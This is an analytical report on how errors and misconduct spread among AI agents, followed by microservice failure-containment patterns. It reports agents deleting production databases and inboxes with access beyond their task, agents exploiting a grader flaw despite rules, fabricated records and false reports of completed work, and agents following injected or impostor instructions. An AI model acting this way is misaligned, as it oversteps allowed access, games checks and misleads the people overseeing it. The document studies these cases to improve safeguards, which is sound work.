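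After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told Ash about an invented emergency involving a named person and ordered it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list. Within minutes, several recipients asked the researcher about the message. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but the site had suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason.

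The impostor had ordered the broadcast, so Ash didn't decide by itself to pass on an alarm. But a suspended account was the only barrier between one false statement and every reader Ash could reach. In the shop, those readers would include every customer who had ever written to the support inbox.

In an earlier test, a researcher asked Ash to post what looked like an official notice on Moltbook, with hidden instructions for any agent that read it. Ash found the instructions, which would have made other agents send out data and spread a false story, and refused to post them. It refused again when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

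The notice had obvious signs of an attack, but the false emergency, like Triage's refund note, was written in plain words and seemed to come from a trusted source.

Jarvis had direct access to its email server's stored data, which it didn't need. A researcher claimed that a bank account number in one email was wrong and urged Jarvis to edit the stored record directly. Jarvis refused and kept to the normal mail interface. This is one agent's behaviour in one conversation, and narrower permissions would have made the edit impossible whatever Jarvis decided.

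Documents can carry instructions between agents as well. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a document of rules for the chat server and save a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added harmful rules. After a reminder to check the document, Ash followed them. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and in a related test it removed people from the server. Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained the rules' purpose, although neither a person nor the document had told it to.

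Ash passed on a link rather than a copy, so the researcher could keep changing what Jarvis would read. An honest mistake would spread the same way. If the shop's owner kept the refund policy in one linked file and mistyped a limit, every agent that opened the file would get the wrong limit. Correcting the file would then fix the limit for everyone, whereas separate copies would stay wrong. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis acted on the rules, so the case shows only that the document spread.

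Agents can also spread false reports about their own work. When a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret password, Ash reset its email program, lost access to its mail and announced that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email on the provider's website. Ash later wrote about the episode on Moltbook, and an agent from outside the study put Ash on a list of offenders for stealing a password, although the researcher it belonged to had asked for the deletion.

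### A library of invalid solutions

Paglieri and colleagues gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 problems to solve in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the problems ranged from simple exercises to open conjectures. An automatic grader checked each submission. When it accepted one, the system added the solution to a library that every agent could read and closed that problem to the other agents. The agents could also use a public message board and private messages. Their standing instructions forbade cheating and warned that a cheating agent would get no credit.

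The agents started at 11:18 and had correctly solved 37 problems by 12:15. One agent then found a flaw that made the grader accept invalid solutions. Over the next 27 minutes, agents submitted invalid solutions to all 34 remaining problems, and the grader accepted them. They averaged one every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds for the genuine solutions, even though the remaining problems were probably harder.

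The invalid solutions spread mostly through the library. Agents that looked there for useful techniques found them, worked out why the grader had accepted them, and saved the method in their own notes. The method also spread through private messages. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups by how they responded.

| Group | Share of agents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
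| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Objectors | 24% | Refused to use it and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on genuine proofs and never noticed |

Fourteen agents cheated, but more than that objected. Some messaged their peers, posted public warnings or proposed fixes to the grader. Others filed bug reports or stopped work in protest. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes one agent that confirmed the flaw in a private test, refused to use it, warned everyone and quit.

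None of this could stop the spread, because the objectors had no power over the library or the grader. They could not dispute or remove a solution, or penalise the agent that submitted it. Their complaints went to a feedback address that nobody read until the run was over. A boycott only left more problems for the cheating agents. It also all happened so quickly that most agents never learned there was anything to object to.

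The same conditions help explain the converts. They saw invalid solutions enter the library without penalty, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff. They also kept losing problems to agents that had done far less work.

The cheating agents were breaking a rule they had read, so this case is a poor guide to how often innocent errors spread. But a reader of the library was in much the same position as Billing, because each invalid solution came with the grader's approval, just as Triage's figure came with a matching order. The unaware agents made no mistake and believed no false claim, but shared state still harmed them because the problems they were working on were closed while they were working on them.

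The Next Web reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs. But all the agents ran on the same model and competed for the same credit. Agents with different jobs and no scoreboard would have less reason to copy a shortcut.

Paglieri and colleagues argue against cutting off communication as a remedy, because the objectors discovered the cheating by reading the library and warned others through a message board. The researchers favour keeping such channels open to inspection and adding ways to settle disputes and impose gradually stronger penalties.

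### The contact list that never existed

AI Village's best-documented false belief arose among agents that were cooperating and had not broken any rules. In June 2025, four agents were organising a public event in San Francisco. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* recounts that OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.

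All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. The empty file probably made things worse, because an agent searching for the list would now find a file with the right name.

Tekofsky estimates that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents worked two hours a day, so the whole fleet lost about four working days. The event still took place, and 23 people came.

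These agents' memory system helps explain why the search lasted so long. Kozobarich describes how each agent updates its memory file after 40 actions and condenses the file when it gets too long. This process usually keeps a conclusion but often drops the doubt attached to it. A line such as "o3 mentioned a list, nobody has found it" could easily become "recover the list". The agent would then start its next session from that line, with no record of how weak the original evidence was.

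A person's correction doesn't automatically override such a record. Kozobarich also describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it didn't exist, the agents treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them because their logs recorded a long search, even though a record of searching was no evidence that the document existed.

In another Village episode, the agents misread real evidence. The Claude agents had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and were promoting it to charities. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025) reports that only Heifer International answered, sending separate rejections to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof".

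The claim grew from one email to the next, from Heifer finding the tool valuable, to a senior director having tested it, to the charity using it around the world. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood its own rejection and recorded it in memory. The same memory file also contained Sonnet 4.5's claim, and Opus 4.1 wrote dozens of emails based on that claim without resolving the contradiction.

The Claude agents' next project weakens the case for blaming Sonnet 4.5's message alone. They wrote to journalists about a puzzle game, with no misread letter to prompt exaggeration. Most began accurately, but after roughly five to ten emails they were inventing users and testimonials. Some of the exaggeration about Heifer would probably have happened without any sharing, although sharing did give the agents the same exaggeration to build on.

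Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two projects, most of which contained factual errors. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The organisers then told them not to send unsolicited email.

### Agreement as evidence

In *Agents of Chaos*, two Claude agents named Doug and Mira correctly dismissed an email as a trick, but the method they used could not have revealed a mistake. A researcher had emailed both of them, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. The agents discussed the email on Discord, where one of them described their agreement as "good redundancy".

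Both agents were right about the email. But each had relied on Andy's Discord account to confirm that Andy still controlled it, and an impostor would have given the same confirmation. If the account had been stolen, both agents would have been wrong, so the second opinion added no protection.

Agents can also reach agreement based on evidence that one of them imagined. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes a contest in March 2026 in which 12 Village agents built a computer game together. Each day, a secret dice roll could make an agent a saboteur, who had to slip a reference to an egg into the game. DeepSeek-V3.2 announced that it had found the letters "EGG" in the spacing of a program by GPT-5. According to Kozobarich, DeepSeek had itself assigned the letters to irregular spaces. Every other agent joined DeepSeek in voting GPT-5 out for the day, although GPT-5 was never a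 saboteur.

The same group dropped a true accusation. Kozobarich recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the group chat that it was a saboteur, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it, even after another agent produced the time-stamped log. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 eventually apologised for spreading unverified information. The rules told the agents to expect sabotage, so they were more suspicious than colleagues in ordinary work would be. Still, they could have settled both disputes by checking the code or the log, but each time they gave more weight to a confident statement.

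*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a report by an outside observer, Floomf2653, describes a case from August 2026 in which the rules assigned no agent to be a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.6 had taken out a loan in the currency of a prediction-market website, and somebody broke into Opus 4.6's account shortly before the loan was due. GLM-5.2, which was assigned to look after the other agents' well-being, then described messages from users who wanted the loan repaid as a coordinated pressure campaign. Opus 4.6 wrote in its memory that it should ignore all such pressure, and the next day it refused to repay.

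That day, Claude Opus 4.5 read a message it had sent earlier, passing on a request for repayment. The message didn't fit the story the agents had by then agreed on, so Opus 4.5 concluded that somebody had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 took the supposed impersonation as one more sign of the campaign. Opus 4.5 had forwarded the request to one user but had never sent that user Opus 4.6's refusal, so the conversation looked strange a day later.

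Floomf2653 worked alone from time-stamped logs and inferred from the order of events that GLM-5.2's label led to the refusal. The break-in was real, so some suspicion was reasonable. Tekofsky found that agents from late 2025 were generally more truthful than those from the spring, and that GPT-5.2, unlike o3, had not invented resources. The loan episode suggests that newer agents can still mislead each other by misinterpreting real events.

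### Corrections that worked

Agents can also use a shared channel to correct each other. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Later, Andy gave both agents a routine reminder to deal with their email, and each posted a summary of its work in their shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary, noticed that the researcher had asked them both to do the same thing, and warned Mira that it looked like manipulation. Mira agreed to stop accepting such requests and asked Andy for guidance.

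Nobody had told the two agents, Doug and Mira, to compare their decisions. They ran on the same model but had responded differently, and Doug noticed. The warning came too late to stop the file from being moved, but it could protect Mira the next time. Shapira and colleagues also saw a danger in agents sharing judgments about people, which led them to stage the false emergency with Ash.

Another exchange between Doug and Mira went well because Mira tested Doug's advice. Doug explained how it downloaded research papers, but Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. Mira tried each suggestion, reported exactly what had failed, and eventually succeeded with a different address that Doug proposed. Advice about a download is easy to test because the file either arrives or doesn't, but Billing has no such signal to tell it whether Triage's refund figure is right.

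Sharing information also helped the Village agents in a contest to win as many computer games as possible. They announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the contest without a group chat, agents stuck with the first game they tried. The repeat contest is one of the few things in these projects that resembles a control group.

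The Village's most successful correction came after its organisers intervened. For weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro had blamed its computer troubles on an adversary. Tekofsky had already reported that Gemini's complaints about broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. In June 2026, the organisers made helping Gemini the goal of the whole Village. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* explains that the other agents could also take over its computer on request. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that Gemini ran basic network tests that disproved its theory, and withdrew the theory the same afternoon.

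The organisers eventually gave up on correcting o3. After months in which it kept spreading invented information, they removed it from the Village.

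## Company incidents, incident counts and surveys

The organisers of AI Village could read a log of everything their agents did. When a company's agent makes a mistake, outsiders usually have only what the owner and the suppliers choose to publish, often while blaming each other. For a handful of cases from 2026, those accounts are detailed enough to show which credential the agent used and why it gave access to so much.

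### A token for web addresses

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment. This is a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

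According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent then took these steps:

1. It ran into a mismatch between credentials in staging.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk at Railway.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single deletion request with that token.

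The volume held both the production database, which customers used, and Railway's backups of the volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of the cause, but this one fits the events.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that an owner can narrow a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account.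 Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave more access than the work required.

Both may be partly right. The three kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab does not describe one that could change a web address but not delete a volume. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed to change the addresses of live services, he would have needed a production token, which might also have been able to delete the volume.

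PocketOS's agent could reach the whole Railway account as soon as it could open a file that held a key to the account. The shop's Coder is in the same position when it can read a file that holds Billing's key.

Two safeguards failed to prevent the deletion. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, though the agent later treated the rule as covering it. Railway's web dashboard waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion so that users can change their minds, but the agent used an older part of the API, which deleted the volume immediately.

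A single request did the damage, so revoking the token a minute later would have saved nothing. The effects on customers, however, kept growing. On Saturday people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Because the backup was old, it lacked the accounts of newer customers, whom the payment service Stripe was still billing.

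When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, but that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two men were in contact, so PocketOS spent far longer waiting to learn whether the data still existed than Railway spent restoring it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API.

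Later accounts have got details of the case wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's hosting service. Crane and Abdelwahab both say it was a Railway token, and both print the agent's command, which calls Railway's API. Their version is much more reliable because they disagreed about who was to blame, and Railway had no reason to claim an Amazon token as its own.

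### A live database in the wrong field

Crane never meant his agent to have the token, but the developer described in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gave an agent access to a database on purpose. In July 2026, the developer, who ran a small website, connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database at Supabase, a hosting service, and let it read the code, run commands and fix problems by itself.

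The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure and keeps a history of changes to it, called migrations. Versions of Prisma before the latest one replay this history in a spare "shadow" database to work out what the database should look like. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database without asking at the start of every run, because the shadow database is supposed to be disposable. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of one.

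The agent ran a Prisma command called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison, and gave it the address of the live database. Prisma emptied the database and started to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users and reviews, and two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

Within minutes, the agent noticed the damage and told the developer it was at fault. Backups saved only part of the data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

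Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing records in much the same way, but it used its own permission, whereas Prisma used the login the agent gave it.

Antipov puts much of the blame on the agent's access, because the developer had not set up a separate test database, a restricted role or a manual confirmation. Madden, who writes for Prisma, calls such cases failures of tools rather than of agents, and presents a new version that has no shadow database. That argument benefits Prisma, but Madden is also admitting that the old design was dangerous. Read-only access would have prevented the wipe, but it would also have stopped the agent from fixing the database's structure, which was part of its job. A separate test database would have let the agent do that work without risking the live data.

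A confirmation step would help only if the agent couldn't skip it. Madden notes that when a database tool blocks a deletion, the error message often includes the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Madden links this to another case, in which an agent given a request about one field dropped 87 tables. In that case, too, a configuration file pointed at the production database.

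One mistake can also harm two projects that share infrastructure. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* recounts how Alexey Grigorev, founder of the teaching site DataTalks.Club, was building a new website in March 2026 on the production infrastructure that DataTalks.Club's course platform already used. A Claude Code agent created some duplicates by mistake, and when it tried to delete them, it also deleted the course platform's database. AWS restored the data within 24 hours. The course platform had nothing to do with the agent's task, just as the second customer's $600 refund had nothing to do with Triage's mistake.

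### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, trying to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected an agent to her main email inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the program behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. The agent had done well on a test inbox for weeks, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

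The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* reports her explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when the program shortens earlier text to make room for more. The AI Village agents similarly lost the doubts attached to a claim when they condensed their memory files. Yue's main inbox was larger than the test inbox, and more email fills the available space sooner, so weeks of testing may never have triggered the problem.

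The agent had permission to delete email, although it only needed to read email to make suggestions. With read-only access, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue ordered the agent by instant message to stop, but it kept deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. An order sent by chat is just more text for the agent, which may not read or obey it before its next action. Shutting down the program stops the agent either way. In the shop, a similar mistake would remove email that all four agents rely on, and the owner would need to know which machine Triage was running on to shut it down.

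### A forum answer at Meta

Meta had a second incident in March 2026, in which the harm came through a message. The Information reported it from internal documents, and Meta confirmed that it happened. An engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without approval.

ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that a Meta engineer followed an AI agent's wrong answer, which exposed huge amounts of company data, including sensitive user data, for more than two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It also said that no user data was mishandled, which is possible if the engineers who had access didn't misuse it.

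Meta disputed that the agent had caused the incident. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the agent only answered a question, and that the engineer could have avoided the problem by making other checks. The spokesperson added that a footer identified the answer as automated, and that the employee's reply showed they knew this.

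If so, the agent's credential only had to permit posting on a forum. The change that exposed the data presumably used the engineer's permissions, so a person was in Billing's position. Narrowing the agent's access to Meta's data would have made no difference. Requiring someone to approve each post might have helped, but only if that person had spotted the error. The footer also shows the limits of provenance, a record of who produced a piece of information, since the engineer knew where the advice came from and followed it anyway.

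### What Cyera counted

Individual cases don't show how common such damage is. Cyera, which sells data-security software, has made one of the larger attempts to count it. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They drew on the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records and to select and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand.

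This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev sort their incidents as follows.

| Type of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or extra permissions | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Interrupted services or physical disruption | 30 |
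| Hidden errors, such as invented records or false test results | 23 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem*, a separate analysis of a random sample of 500, uses five categories, so the company hasn't settled on one set of categories.

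Individual records also need checking. The entry on PocketOS says that some data was permanently lost, although Crane and Railway had announced the recovery a month before Cyera published its count. Three incidents each involve a $47,000 bill from agents stuck in a loop. That may be a coincidence, or the collection may include several versions of one story.

The collection is also broader than its label suggests. It includes stalled robotaxis, which are very different from an agent with an API key. In another example, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency trading position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from one of the user's wallets to another. The user still had the money, but the access needed to close the position evidently also allowed the transfer, much as Triage's token allowed it to edit an order.

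Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. That is plausible, but without knowing how many agents were in use, nobody can tell whether the average agent became more or less likely to do damage. People may also have become more likely to report these incidents once they had heard of similar ones.

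Cyera did not count how many incidents involved several agents or a shared credential. Most of the incidents reported here and in Cyera's examples involve one agent. They are good evidence of how far a credential can reach, but they can't show how often one agent's mistake misleads another. Incidents in a fleet might be reported less often partly because the harm is harder to trace. PocketOS could trace the harm to one command, while the shop's owner would have to follow a wrong number through a note, an altered order and a payment.

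### Why dramatic cases dominate

A deleted database makes an attractive story because it has an obvious victim, an exact time and often an apology from the agent that people can share as a screenshot. According to Leib, Crane's post received more than 6.8 million views. Yue's job also made her story more attractive, and she might have attracted little notice if she had worked in accounting. Fortune (2026) calls her the most talked about person at Meta for one day in February.

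Smaller failures are more likely to end up in a support forum. *Incident Report*, by the Railway customer murphycrews, describes a session in which Railway's own agent tried to fix a service that kept failing to start. The service already had storage and working credentials for it, but the agent didn't check. It created new storage, overwrote the credentials and applied the change without asking, although Abdelwahab writes that the agent holds destructive changes for the user to review. When the user pointed out the mistake, the agent asked the user for the original credentials. This is one customer's account, but this kind of failure matters to a fleet because every other program that used those credentials would have stopped working too.

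Halamish and Tokarev believe that exposed secrets and excessive permissions are especially underreported, because a company can fix them quietly or never notice them. Hidden errors must be even harder to count. If the shop's customer had kept the extra $945 and said nothing, the owner might never have learned of the mistake, and it would not have appeared in a public database.

### Surveys of companies

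Surveys can reach companies that never publish their failures, and they produce much larger numbers. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a Trellix survey of 600 chief information security officers, which found insider risk from AI agents at 95% of companies. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) summarises a SailPoint report in which 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behaviour, such as agents getting into systems without authorisation.

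Two more surveys both reported a figure of 65%, but they measured different things. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 65% of enterprises in a survey by the research firm EMA had seen agents go beyond their intended scope. Claw Times reports that in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Token Security, 65% of organisations had experienced at least one cybersecurity incident caused by agents in the past 12 months.

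Much of the difference between 65% and 95% could come from the wording. When Triage edits an order, it goes beyond its intended scope. Most owners would call that unexpected, but fewer would call it a cybersecurity incident, because nobody attacked anything. An agent that opens a file it doesn't need has also gone beyond its scope, even if no harm follows.

The share of companies with at least one incident also depends heavily on how many agents each company runs. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year. A company with 10 agents has a 9.6% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With 100 agents the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The agents are equally reliable in all three companies, so a company with four agents can infer very little about its own risk from a figure of 65%.

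In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, data exposure was the most common consequence of agent incidents, at 61%, followed by disrupted operations at 43%, while 35% reported financial losses. If these are percentages of the organisations that had an incident, about 23% of all those surveyed lost money because of an agent. The survey does not give the amounts lost, which could range from a few hours of wasted API charges to losses large enough to ruin a quarter's results.

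Most of these surveys come from companies that sell remedies. Trellix sells security software, and SailPoint and Token Security sell access-control products. All three stand to gain if buyers believe that agents are out of control. Their figures may still be accurate, but a company that pays for a survey can choose the questions and which answers to put in the headline.

None of these percentages measures how many companies let several agents use one account, or how many let credentials stay valid between tasks, known as standing access. A company could give every agent its own short-lived token and still be among the 65%. To measure the effect of sharing, researchers would need to ask how many agents use each credential, then compare incidents per agent at companies that do and don't share credentials.

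Trellix also reports that companies take an average of 15 hours to detect and respond to these incidents. The deletion at PocketOS would have finished long before then. In the shop, that would be soon enough to correct Triage's record before Reporter wrote Friday's summary, but probably too late to stop Billing from paying the $1,050.

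## What microservice engineering learned about containing failures

If a company takes 15 hours to respond when an agent goes wrong, it needs safeguards that act automatically. Engineers who run large websites have been building such safeguards for about two decades. Many large sites consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. A retailer might have one service for its catalogue, one for baskets and one for payments. When the payment service fails, the services that call it may wait, try again or fail as well, so a fault in one program can take down the whole site.

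### How overload spreads

Most cascading failures start with overload, according to *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running). In one example, a group of servers handles 1,000 requests a second until another group fails and its traffic raises the load to 1,200. The servers run short of memory and processing time, and some crash, which leaves more work for the rest. The group then completes far fewer than 1,000 requests a second.

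Retries make an overload worse. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and a second later the callers resend those along with 10,100 new ones. The service now rejects 200, then 300. Cutting traffic to a level that used to be safe may not help if the overload has left few servers working. If only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic may have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover.

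### Failures that outlast their cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, named this problem "metastable failure". A system stays overloaded after the original cause has ended, because something inside it keeps creating extra work. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, thought the paper overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering and health care already knew the problem well.

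*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains how common efficiency measures make a system vulnerable. For example, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, so the system can now serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that level of traffic, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

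Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and listed 21 failures that were metastable or plausibly so. Retries kept 11 of them going, and in more than half, engineers had to reduce the load directly before the system recovered. The reports varied in detail, so some classifications are judgement calls.

The shop's cascade, in which Coder changes correct prices, could outlast its cause in the same way. Correcting the original $1,050 wouldn't stop it, because the wrong prices would keep producing new refunds. The owner would have to pause Coder and restore the prices.

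Amazon's outage of October 2025 began when two programs interfered with each other, and it continued after the interference had ended. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, programs find DynamoDB, a database service, through DNS, which turns names into network addresses. One program writes plans that list the current addresses. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, apply the plans independently, so the work continues if one copy fails.

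An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On 19 October, one Enactor ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it acted, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another Enactor, which was clearing out old plans, deleted that plan while it was in use. This removed every address for the database in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, and no Enactor could restore them.

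Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., after about two and a half hours. But the program that manages Amazon's physical servers had to renew an agreement with each of them, and so many agreements had lapsed that renewals timed out before the program could finish them. Each timeout added more work to its queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had to slow incoming work and restart some of the program's machines, and the program finished the renewals at 5:28 a.m.

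Automatic health checks, meant as a safeguard, then caused more trouble by testing new servers before their network settings had arrived and taking working equipment out of service. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal. The whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours.

Billing could make the same mistake as the Enactor if it read Triage's note in the morning and paid in the afternoon, after the owner had corrected the record. To avoid this, Billing has to check the record immediately before it pays.

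### Timeouts and capped retries

A timeout is the longest a caller will wait for an answer. Without one, a stuck request holds on to a thread, and a server has a limited number of threads to do its work. Google gives the example of a service with 1,000 threads that receives 1,000 requests a second, 5% of which never finish. If callers wait 100 seconds, the stuck requests alone need 5,000 threads, and about 80% of all requests fail. With a one-second timeout, the stuck requests would need only 50 threads.

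A timeout that is too short makes callers abandon healthy requests and send them again. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends choosing an acceptable share of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of requests normally finish. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of the field, suggests slightly more than the time within which 95% finish, which would abandon almost one healthy request in 20.

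Retries help when a failure is brief or rare, but they multiply when several layers of a system each retry. Suppose a web page calls a front-end service, which calls a back-end service, which calls a database. If the page and both services each make up to four attempts, one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to a database that is already overloaded. If only one layer retries, the click produces at most four. Google and Amazon both advise against retrying at several layers.

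The caller should also wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, up to a fixed maximum. Engineers call this exponential backoff. They add jitter, a random extra delay, because callers that failed at the same moment would otherwise all retry together. Google also suggests a retry budget for each server process, such as 60 retries a minute, after which the process lets requests fail instead of retrying them.

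### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. Nygard popularised the idea in his book *Release It!*, and Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, describes its three states:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. A success resets the count to zero.
- Open: once the count reaches a threshold, five in Fowler's example, the breaker returns an error at once without making the call.
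- Half-open: after a waiting period, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

The caller still needs a fallback when the breaker is open. Fowler suggests that a shop could queue a card payment for later or show a customer slightly old data.

Amazon's engineers are less keen on circuit breakers, because a system that switches between two modes is hard to test and can take longer to recover. They prefer to give each caller an allowance of retries that refills at a steady rate. Once a caller has used up its allowance, it can retry only at that rate.

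### Bulkheads, cells and shuffle sharding

O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, an extract from Nygard's book, is named after the walls that divide a ship into watertight compartments so that one hole doesn't sink it. In *Failure Comes in Flavors Part II*, Nygard describes two services, Foo and Bar, that both call a third, Baz. If they share all of Baz's servers, a surge of requests from Foo can leave none available for Bar. If each has its own pool of Baz's servers, Foo can exhaust only its own pool, but it also can't use Bar's idle servers when demand is high.

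A cell takes the same idea further. It is a complete copy of an application, with its own servers and data, that serves only some of the customers. Amazon Builders' Library's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains why spare servers alone aren't enough. Suppose eight servers are shared by all customers, and one customer sends a request that crashes any server that handles it. The other servers take over one after another and crash too, until all eight are down. If the servers are split into four pairs, each serving a quarter of the customers, the request crashes only one pair, and only that quarter loses service.

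Shuffle sharding lets the pairs overlap. Eight workers can form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs, so two customers assigned pairs at random have a 1 in 28 chance of sharing both workers. A customer who shares just one worker with the customer causing the failure can still use the other. Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, gives each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations.

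### Failed messages and repeated operations

Services can also communicate through a queue, where the sender leaves a message and the receiver collects it when ready. The queue normally deletes a message once the receiver confirms that it has processed it. If a message crashes the receiver, the queue delivers it again, which may cause another crash. Engineers therefore limit the number of attempts, after which the queue moves the message to a holding area, usually called a dead-letter queue. Other messages can then get through while someone investigates the failed one.

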